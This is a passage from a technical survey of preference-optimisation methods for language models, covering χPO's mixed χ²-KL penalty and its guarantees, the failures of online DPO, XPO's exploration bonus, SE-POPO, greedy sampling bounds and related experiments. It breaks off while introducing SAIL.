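Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Each divergence is the average of some function f(z) over the reference policy's responses, with f(z) = ½(z − 1)² for χ² and z log z for KL. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response to a prompt. In symbols,

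r(x, y) = β f′(z) + Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. With KL alone, f′(z) is log z plus a constant, which leads to DPO.

With χ² alone, f′(z) = z − 1, and the equation can fail. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and β = 0.1. The equation requires their ratios to differ by 10, but the ratios must add up to 2, so the worse response's ratio would have to be −4, which is impossible. The optimum gives that response a probability of zero, and the equation doesn't hold there.

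The KL term prevents this. Adding the two derivatives gives χPO's link function,

φ(z) = z + log z.

Since log z falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, the optimum keeps every probability positive and the equation holds for all responses. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − βφ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ).

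The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. True rewards lie between 0 and R, so their differences never exceed R in size and clipping does not affect the correct answer. Apart from the clip, the only change from DPO is the extra z outside the logarithm. The KL term is needed only for the derivation, and Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee when its weight is any positive number up to 1.

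For large z, φ(z) is close to z, so a response's ratio grows roughly linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. At the optimum no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β, whereas with the KL penalty alone the ratio can be as large as e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

With β = 0.1 in the earlier example where C won its only comparison, the KL penalty alone produces a policy that almost always gives C, while the mixed penalty produces one that gives C 2% of the time and A 98%. If C's true reward is 2 below A's, the mixed penalty reduces the loss relative to A from about 2 to about 0.04.

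### The guarantee and the choice of β

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The reference policy generated both responses in every pair.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- The policy class Π contains the optimum of the mixed objective.
- For every policy in the class, the implicit rewards βφ(z) of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's average reward falls short of any target policy's by at most a constant times

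ε√C + βC + ε²/β, where ε = V e^(2R) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

C is now the target's average ratio, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of comparisons. The bound holds for all targets at once, and it does not depend on the coverage of other policies.

The proof has three steps. First, minimising the loss fits the implicit reward by maximum likelihood, so the implicit reward is accurate to within about ε on the data. Second, the policy χPO returns exactly maximises the mixed objective for its own implicit reward, so its penalised score is at least as high as the target's.

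The third step compares those scores with the true rewards. The target's score is too low by at most about ε√C + βC. The learned policy's implicit reward may be too high by ε√Ĉ, where Ĉ is its own average ratio and can be very large. But the penalty subtracts about βĈ/2, which leaves ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2, and this is at most ε²/(2β) for any Ĉ. A KL penalty cannot limit the error this way because it is at most β log Ĉ, which grows much more slowly than √Ĉ.

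The term βC is bias, the error from being too cautious about the target, and ε²/β is the error from overoptimisation. Suppose ε = 0.01 and C = 2.

| β | Bias | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes the bound proportional to √(C/n), but it requires knowing how well the data covers the target. Otherwise, a developer can set β = ε and get a bound proportional to C/√n for all targets. For a target with C = 100, getting the same bound then takes 100 times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues show that under slightly stronger assumptions some β achieves the √(C/n) rate for every target, but they don't know how to find it from data.

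The constants in Huang and colleagues' appendix are large. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 1 and only two policies in the class, the bound at 95% confidence stays above 1, the whole range of the reward, until n reaches about 3.7 million. The factor e^(2R), like κ in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and each additional unit of reward range multiplies the required data by about 55. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which policies χPO can compete with than for predicting how much data a developer needs.

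In the two-prompt example where RPO fails, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy for the wrong reward function gives the worthless response a₂ 69% of the time. χPO's policy for the same reward function gives a₂ 0.05% of the time and the safe response a₀ 99.9% of the time.

χPO can also use a smaller β. At β = 0.01, it still gives a₂ only 0.2% of the time. On the other prompt, where a₀ is better than the rest by only 0.04, it chooses a₀ 90% of the time. A KL-regularised policy at β = 0.054, the threshold below which it overoptimises, manages 67%.

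Even so, χPO does not find a₁, the best response to the first prompt. The reward of a₁ is 0.5 higher than that of a₀, but its C is 20,000. The dataset may well contain no example of a₁, in which case no offline algorithm could tell it apart from a₂. χPO is guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data covers.

### Responses outside the comparisons

The assumption about V matters more than it seems to, because χPO's loss does not directly penalise a policy for giving responses outside the dataset. Like DPO's loss, it depends only on the responses in the dataset.

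This example returns to Song and colleagues' three-response problem, but with a reference probability of one in a billion for y₃. The rewards of y₁ and y₂ are 0.1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The optimum of χPO's objective gives y₁ 62% of the time and y₂ 38%. A policy that gives y₁ 25%, y₂ 12% and y₃ 63% has the same loss on comparisons between y₁ and y₂.

The theorem excludes the second policy because its implicit reward for y₃ is about 63 million, far above any sensible V. With V = 2, no policy in the class can give any response more than 21 times as often as the reference does, so the probability of y₃ stays below 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. For DPO, the same limit on implicit rewards would allow a policy to give a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as often as the reference does. The χ² term therefore makes a bound on implicit rewards restrict the policy much more tightly, but something still has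 to enforce the bound.

In theory, one can remove every policy that violates this condition before training, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice because it would mean checking every pair of responses. The clip in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset. When both responses in a pair become much less likely than they were under the reference policy, z is close to zero, so χPO's loss is nearly the same as DPO's and offers little extra protection against likelihood displacement. How χPO treats unseen responses in a real model therefore depends partly on the architecture and optimiser, as it does for DPO.

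Huang and colleagues also analyse a version with an explicit reward model, χ²-RLHF, which avoids this problem. It samples responses from the current policy, as PPO does, and subtracts

β · π(y|x)/(π_ref(y|x) + ηπ(y|x))

from each one's reward. The small number η keeps the penalty from exceeding β/η. The largest η that the theorem allows puts this limit at 8R, which is still much larger than any possible gain in reward. A policy that gave y₃ 63% of the time would quickly sample it and pay the penalty. The guarantee no longer depends on V, but it includes two additional errors, one from using a finite number of unlabelled prompts and one from imperfect policy optimisation.

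Both versions also assume that the policy class contains the optimum of the regularised objective. The same kind of assumption fails in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where DPO makes the policy worse despite good coverage, so the χPO theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

### Tests on summaries and chat

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on about 93,000 comparisons, with the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser for both methods. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with the dataset's summaries on 512 prompts. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

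| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard set-up for DPO, and the difference between the methods is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapsed, while χPO still won about half the time. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β. It can still overoptimise, as its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between two and four passes.

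These runs used a modified version of the loss from the theorem. Very large or very small values of the ratio z can make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced φ(z) with z^α + γ log z and limited the range of the first term. For each setting, they chose α from 1/4 and 1, and γ from 0.1 and 1. Their table of settings lists 1.25 and 2 in place of the α values, and these are probably values of 1 + α. If so, five of the six χPO results used α = 1/4.

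With R = 1 and β = 0.05, a fourth root allows ratios of around 160,000, compared with 21 for the original link function. Huang and colleagues say their proof extends to this weaker penalty with a slower rate, but don't write out the analysis. The search also gave χPO some tuning at each β that DPO did not get. This extra tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more at β = 0.005, but it could contribute to the smaller differences.

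Other researchers have since tested χPO on larger models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a new method, PEPO, and with DPO plus a supervised loss. PEPO trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. The models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback with small adapters instead of full fine-tuning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared their responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 with responses from before preference training.

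| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. χPO clearly beats the supervised variant on Mistral but not on Llama, and PEPO beats both. Each figure comes from a single training run at the method's best epoch, so the table doesn't show whether χPO degrades less over long training. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

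The theorem assumes that responses come from the reference policy, but UltraFeedback's come from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues show how much this can matter in a problem with three responses. The best one makes up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time. χPO therefore treats it as poorly covered and fails to choose it, despite plenty of evidence in the data that it is good. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the optimum of χPO's objective gives the best response only about 12% of the time, using Barla and colleagues' β of 0.001 and a reward advantage of 0.5. In their experiment, χPO does better than DPO when the reference policy matches the data.

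PEPO's guarantee holds even when the reference policy does not match the data. However, the proof covers only policies that treat every response separately, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for language models.

Evidence on how χPO performs with larger models is lacking. Barla and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model with PEPO, but they compared PEPO with χPO only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The 2025 and 2026 developers' recipes described earlier use DPO, PPO and GRPO, not χPO.

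### Preferences without a reward function

Everything so far assumes that a reward function explains people's choices. If preferences contain cycles, there may be no best response. A common alternative goal is the minimax winner, the policy whose worst-case win rate against any other policy is highest. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time.

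Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a minimax winner. They construct two problems in which the data covers a minimax winner well, with a largest ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two problems some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

Three responses are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose the data contains only A and B, which each win half of their comparisons. There are two possibilities for C:

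- C always beats B but loses to A 75% of the time, so A is a minimax winner.
- C always beats A but loses to B 75% of the time, so B is a minimax winner.

The data covers A and B equally well and looks the same in both cases. If the policy always gives A, C might beat it every time. An even mix of A and B loses to C 62.5% of the time in either case. The best compromise is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, but some opponent still beats that policy 58% of the time.

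With a reward function, C would not affect the comparison between A and B. Here the quality of A depends on how it does against C, so the data must also cover possible opponents.

The iterative version of χPO works under a condition between single-policy and global coverage. It first fits a preference model to the human comparisons, which predicts how often one response beats another. It then repeats the following steps:

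1. Sample an opponent's response from the current policy.
2. Score other responses by how well the preference model predicts they would do against it.
3. Fit a new policy to the differences in score, using pairs of responses from the reference policy, with the mixed penalty and a second penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The method needs no new human labels, because the preference model supplies the scores.

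The guarantee requires the data to cover a policy that does nearly as well against the learned policy as the strongest opponent does. It does not require the data to cover every policy. The three-response example fails even this weaker condition, because C never appears in the data and can be the strongest opponent.

Each round is an ordinary regression problem, so the algorithm avoids a worst-case search over preference models. But the theorem requires many rounds. For example, it requires 20,000 with 100,000 human comparisons, as many unlabelled pairs and a limit of 2 on the differences the regression can predict. Huang and colleagues tested only the basic version of χPO, so it is unclear how well the iterative version would work with fewer rounds.

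## Collecting new comparisons during training: online DPO and XPO

χPO can compete only with policies that its dataset covers. Developers who can collect labels during training have another option, which is to ask people about responses that the dataset lacks.

Online DPO is the simplest method of this kind. It starts from the reference policy and an empty dataset, and each round has three steps:

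1. Draw two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a person, or a model that stands in for one, choose the better response, and add the comparison to the dataset.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far to get the next policy.

A common variant, iterative DPO, labels thousands of pairs per round and runs only a few rounds. HyPO and PPO also sample from the current policy, but neither collects new preference labels. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with new labels, online DPO can remain much worse than the best policy for a very large number of rounds.

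### Fresh labels on the same response

Their counterexample has one prompt and two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The reference policy generates A with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is 3.7 in a million for β = 0.01.

Switching from the reference policy to "always A" raises the reward by ½ and adds a KL penalty of β log(1/π_ref(A)) = 1/8. The switch is therefore worthwhile, and the optimal policy gives A almost every time.

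In the first round, online DPO draws two responses from the reference policy, and both are almost certainly B. A label comparing two identical responses contains no information. The DPO loss for such a pair is log 2 under every policy, so its gradient is zero and the reference policy remains a minimiser. The second round therefore draws from the same policy and almost certainly gets B twice again.

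Nothing changes until A happens to appear. Xie and colleagues prove that, with constant probability (about 37%), every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. For small β, the actual gap is about 3/8.

| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

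Each row has a different reference policy. Lowering β makes rarer responses worth finding, and online DPO can find them only by chance, though sampling itself is no slower. The theorem applies only when β is below about 0.087, and at 0.05 the delay is trivial. Each round is a single comparison, so the last column also gives the number of labels.

Offline DPO fails on the same problem. PPO with a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses also fails, even though PPO samples from the current policy.

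### XPO, line by line

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is Xie and colleagues' solution. Its inputs are the number of rounds T, the KL coefficient β and a new coefficient α. It starts like online DPO, and then each round has four steps:

1. For a prompt x, draw one response from the current policy and a second response, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Have the labeller choose the better one.
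3. Add the comparison to the dataset.
4. Choose the next policy by minimising

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the DPO loss is a sum over all the comparisons so far and the second sum is over all the reference policy's responses so far. After T rounds, XPO returns the best policy from any round, which the developer can identify with validation data.

Minimising the second term, the exploration bonus, lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already gives, so other responses become more likely. The DPO loss limits this effect wherever the comparisons show that the reference policy's responses are good.

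In the two-response problem, suppose the policy class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy, as in Xie and colleagues' proof. After a first round that compares B with itself, both policies have the same DPO loss. But with β = 0.01, the log-probability of B is about 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under the optimal one, so any positive α makes XPO switch to the optimal policy in the second round, where it samples A and compares it with B.

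A wins that comparison only 62% of the time. If A loses, the optimal policy's DPO loss rises 0.28 above the reference policy's, and XPO may switch back. But the bonus grows with every round, so with α = 0.0001, XPO tries A again about 75 rounds later.

Exploration wastes some rounds when the untried response is bad. If A's reward were 0 instead of 1, XPO with the same two policies and α = 0.0001 would still try A in about 4% of rounds. The theorem sets α proportional to 1/√T, so this share falls when the developer plans a longer run.

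Drawing the second response from the reference policy also matters. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and the class contains one policy that strongly favours A and another that strongly favours B. If B wins the first comparison, which happens 38% of the time, online DPO switches to the policy that favours B. With β = 0.01, that policy gives A with probability 2 × 10⁻²². Online DPO then compares B with itself from that point on, even though the reference policy covers both responses perfectly. XPO would keep drawing A from the reference policy half the time, and further comparisons would correct the mistake.

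### Why the bonus amounts to optimism

The bonus in XPO comes from the same algebra as the supervised term in RPO, with the sign reversed. RPO, which is pessimistic, raises the log-probability of its baseline responses, while XPO lowers the log-probability of the reference policy's responses.

An optimistic method looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons but also promises a large gain. That means minimising

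L(r) − η( β log Z − E_ref[r] ),

where L(r) is the loss on the comparisons and η sets the strength of the optimism. The expression in brackets is the KL-penalised value of the best policy for r, minus the reference policy's average reward under r. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward turns it into −β · E_ref[log(π/π_ref)]. The objective becomes, apart from a constant,

DPO loss + ηβ · E_ref[log π(y|x)],

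which is XPO's objective with α = ηβ. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, XPO therefore prefers one under which the best policy would improve most on the reference policy. If that reward function is right, the new policy earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the policy samples the responses that it overrates, and the labels count against it.

### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, XPO's suboptimality, including the KL cost, is at most a constant times

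(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

R is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_cov is its coverability. V is a bound on the policies' implicit rewards, as in χPO's guarantee. The class must also contain the optimal KL-regularised policy, and preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound depends on the best coverage any data distribution could provide, not on the reference policy's coverage. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, the optimal policy gives A about 268,000 times as often as the reference policy does. But the coverability of the two-policy class is at most 2, because neither policy can give a response more than twice as often as a distribution that gives A and B equally often.

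The bound also has no factor of exp(1/β), so a developer can make β very small and still get a useful guarantee for the reward alone. But the bound is useless if C_cov is very large, as it is for a class that includes every possible policy. Xie and colleagues expect C_cov to be much smaller when the policies in the class are similar to one another or spread their probability over many responses. Nobody has measured C_cov for a real language model.

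The theorem also assumes that step 4 finds the exact minimum in every round. The bonus makes the objective non-convex even when the policy is log-linear in fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β approaches zero. But their objective is differentiable, unlike those of most earlier optimistic algorithms, so developers can apply gradient descent to it.

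### XPO's first test

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using labels from a preference model. They compared it with a baseline trained by iterative DPO with the same prompts and settings. They tested the models on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with length control) and Arena-Hard.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
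|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO finished about 2 points ahead on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that separate runs of the same method can differ by 3 to 4 points, so this lead is weak evidence that XPO is better. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy was 73.5% before training, 76.0% after XPO and 72.9% after DPO.

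The experiment also differs from the theory in two ways. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, whereas the algorithm draws one from the reference policy. β was 0.1, which is above the range where the counterexample applies.

The bonus was also very weak. Its coefficient α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of DPO training with β = 0.1, the loss for a pair changes by 0.05 per unit change in a response's log-probability. If both terms are averaged the same way, that effect is 5,000 times as strong as the first-round bonus, so it is hard to attribute much of the difference between the two methods to exploration.

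### When one response is much better than another

XPO's bound contains the same factor e^(2R) as χPO's, so the number of labels it requires also grows exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues considered this an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better choice of comparisons avoids this exponential growth.

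The problem comes from comparing good responses with bad ones. Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 5, and the best possible response has 6. The current response beats the reference response 99.3% of the time, and the best one beats it 99.8% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons of each response with the reference. If labellers compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

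XPO always draws its second response from the reference policy, so it runs into this problem as training progresses. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, draws the second response from a policy called the sampler, which it replaces at intervals. The sampler stays fixed during each interval while the current policy trains against it. The policy at the end of the interval becomes the next sampler.

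The bonus also changes to reward a high predicted win rate against the sampler instead of a high predicted reward. Win rates can be observed directly, so estimating them does not involve dividing by the slope of a nearly flat sigmoid.

A policy with a high win rate may still have a low reward if the sampler is bad, but it improves on the sampler by at least a constant amount, so about R intervals are enough to make the sampler good. Chen and colleagues prove that once the policy's responses are at most 1 better than the sampler's, the loss in reward is at most 20R times the loss in win rate.

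The number of labels needed is proportional to dR⁷/ε², where ε is the target suboptimality and d is the number of features that determine the win rates. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the corresponding factor for XPO, e^(4R), is about 490 million. Both figures ignore constants and smaller factors. The main theorem assumes that win rates are linear in the features, and an appendix extends it to more general models.

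Chen and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, again with three rounds and a model as labeller.

| Method | Win rate, same judge as in training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

Chen and colleagues consider the first column the most relevant, because in practice the same people's preferences would guide both training and evaluation. But the differences are smallest in that column, where SE-POPO and plain DPO are less than a point apart. Both exploration methods also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, which the researchers attribute to the bonus.

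A separate experiment without any bonus compared two sources for the second response. After three rounds of iterative DPO, the win rate over the starting model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues also report that the reward distribution changed little between the second and third rounds when one response came from the reference policy, and more when both came from the current policy.

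Sampling twice from the current policy and sampling from the reference policy, as Xie and colleagues advise, fail in different circumstances. The first is risky when the current policy has almost stopped varying its responses, as can happen with a very small β. The second wastes labels when the current policy has become much better than the reference policy. SE-POPO's changing sampler is a compromise.

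*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bonuses in earlier methods are hard to estimate from limited data. Its method, DEPO, bases the bonus on past comparisons. To measure uncertainty, DEPO represents each response by the language model's internal activations and calculates how well past comparisons cover the difference between two responses. This uncertainty has the same form as the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator, but DEPO adds it instead of subtracting it.

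Zhang and colleagues report better results than several strong baselines, but their regret bound assumes that the pairs sampled in each round already vary in every feature direction. Online DPO fails in the two-response problem because its pairs hardly vary, so the bound assumes much of what exploration is supposed to achieve.

### Greedy sampling and the exp(R/β) bound

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that online training can converge quickly without a bonus. Its algorithm fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, then uses the exact KL-regularised optimum for that model as the next policy. Each new comparison is between a response from this policy and one from the reference policy.

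The proof uses a limit on how far a KL-regularised optimum can be from the reference policy. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. The optimum satisfies

π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The numerator is between 1 and exp(R/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it lies between the same two limits. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible Z, and vice versa, gives

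exp(−R/β) ≤ π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β).

This holds for any reward function with that range, including a wrong one. The reference policy therefore covers every policy that greedy sampling could adopt, with a coefficient of at most exp(R/β). Any response those policies could produce also has nonzero probability under the reference policy, so the algorithm will eventually sample it without deliberate exploration.

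With R = 1, the limits are as follows.

| β | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling's regret, the sum of its suboptimality over T rounds, grows only like log T. The average suboptimality therefore falls like (log T)/T, which is much faster than XPO's 1/√T. The KL penalty makes this possible because a policy's suboptimality is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and for small errors in the reward model, that divergence grows with the square of the error. Xie and colleagues had suggested that sharper bounds should be possible when β is large.

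The regret bound, however, is multiplied by exp(R/β). With β = 0.05 and R = 1, and ignoring other constants, the bound on average suboptimality doesn't fall below 1 until T reaches about 11 billion comparisons. Greedy sampling can stall in the two-response problem, as online DPO does. Until A appears, the data contain no reason to change the reward model, so both responses keep coming from the reference policy or one identical to it.

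The two results are therefore consistent. When R/β is around 1, the reference policy covers every response worth finding, so an exploration bonus adds little. When R/β is large, the best response can be so rare that no training run would be long enough to sample it without one. R/β can be large even with a moderate β if the rewards vary widely. If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, R is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the largest possible ratio between the optimal and reference policies' probabilities for a response, exp(R/β), is 9 × 10¹⁹.

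Wu and colleagues' simulations cover only the first case, with β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and six possible responses. Greedy sampling converged at a similar rate to optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret.

They also prove an offline version, in which greedy optimisation needs no pessimism. For data from the reference policy, the required number of comparisons is (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of reward functions in the class. The product of the first two factors is about 120 for β = 1 and 8 × 10¹⁹ for β = 0.05. Pessimism is therefore unnecessary only when the KL penalty is strong enough to replace it.

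### Coverage that improves during training

A further advantage of online DPO, which the counterexample leaves out, is that the policy produces more informative data once it starts to improve. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can make online DPO converge very quickly without a bonus.

The analysis covers policies whose log-ratio to the reference is linear in fixed features, so finding the optimal policy means finding its weights. Each round of online DPO labels a batch of pairs from the current policy and fits a new policy to that batch. If the batch is large enough, the new weights are closer to the optimal ones. A policy with closer weights covers the optimal policy better, so the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until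 it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

Let C be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy in the class, ρ the maximum length of the weight vector, and ε the target error in the weights. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the two approaches need the following numbers of labels:

- offline DPO: C/ε²
- online DPO: the larger of ρ²/ε² and C · log(ρ/ε)

With C = 10,000, ρ = 10 and ε = 0.1, offline DPO needs a million labels and online DPO about 46,000. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of labels needed for offline training, but in online training it mainly affects how many are needed to get started.

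The counterexample applies to the first batch, which Kim, Yun and colleagues acknowledge must be about as large as C, citing Xie and colleagues' result as the reason. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, a first batch of 1,000 pairs has less than a 1% chance of containing A. A first batch of a million pairs contains A about seven times, so DPO has some data on it to learn from. In the worst case, C grows like e^(2ρ), and for rewards of a fixed range, ρ is proportional to 1/β, so the required batch can again be exponential in 1/β.

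The theorem also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary along every feature direction, and the necessary batch size grows as this variation shrinks. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy in the two-response problem gives B with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Its responses hardly vary, so the theorem's guarantee would need an impractically large batch even if the reference policy gave A often.

Kim, Yun and colleagues avoid both conditions for linear features by drawing half of the responses from a fixed distribution, calculated before training, that represents every feature direction as evenly as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on C. But the calculation requires going through every possible response to every prompt, so it isn't practical for a language model.

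Their experiments suggest that online DPO keeps improving for longer than offline DPO. On TL;DR, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model improved over five rounds of online DPO, while offline DPO levelled off and then got worse after its first pass through the data. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached the following length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
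|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, 3 passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, 1 round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, 2 rounds | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, 3 rounds | 45.4% |

On TL;DR, offline DPO reused the comparisons from the first round, while online DPO received new ones in every round, for five times as many labels in total. Some of the gain may come from the extra labels.

### Choosing informative comparisons at a larger scale

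*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tests exploration while updating both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. An earlier study by members of the same team used uncertainty to choose comparisons for a reward model but left the language model unchanged.

The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model labels the comparisons in place of people. It is based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and was trained on human feedback. The training set has 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and the algorithm updates both models after every 64 labels.

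To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attach to the reward model 100 small networks that each score the responses. For each prompt, the policy samples 16 responses. The algorithm calculates how much the networks disagree about the winner of each possible pair, then sends the pair with the most disagreement to the labeller.

One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would teach the model very little. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral."

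With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from the whole method, which also updates the policy continuously and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, online training eventually collapsed. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also beat the offline baseline, but by a smaller margin.

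Asghari and colleagues project that the measured tenfold saving would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million labels. They fitted a curve to their results and extended it to a billion labels for offline RLHF, 5,000 times as many as they used. The projection depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters, but sampling takes more compute. As described, the algorithm generates about 32 responses per label, 16 to choose the comparison and 16 for an additional policy update, while offline RLHF generates about four. At equal performance, however, the smaller number of labels roughly offsets the additional sampling, since 20,000 labels at 32 responses each require 640,000 responses, compared with 800,000 for offline RLHF with 200,000 labels at four each.

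These results are not direct evidence for XPO. Asghari and colleagues could not make online methods competitive without a separate reward model. Their algorithm also selects informative comparisons only from responses that the current policy samples. In the two-response problem with β = 0.01, drawing 16 responses per label instead of two would reduce the typical wait before A is sampled from about 134,000 labels to about 17,000. XPO's bonus removes this wait by changing the policy itself.

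Uncertainty can also help when developers build a dataset before training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses it to select which responses to label, and reports equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Its two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that such pairs are poor for measuring rewards precisely, since the better response nearly always wins. They can still be useful for fine-tuning, because a clear contrast between a good and a bad response gives the policy a strong signal.

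## Whether the training loop reaches its own optimum: the case of SAIL

XPO's guarantee assumes that every round ends at the exact minimum of its loss. In practice, developers take a limited number of noisy gradient steps and hope to end up close. Researchers have tried to prove that gradient steps reach the optimum in SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), an online relative of DPO.

### A loop between the reward and the policy

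In online preference training, the developer fits a reward model to comparisons of the policy's responses, then trains the policy on that reward model. A change in the reward model changes the policy, which in turn changes the data that the reward model has to fit. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write this as a problem with two levels:

min over r of E[ −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ], with both responses drawn from π_r.

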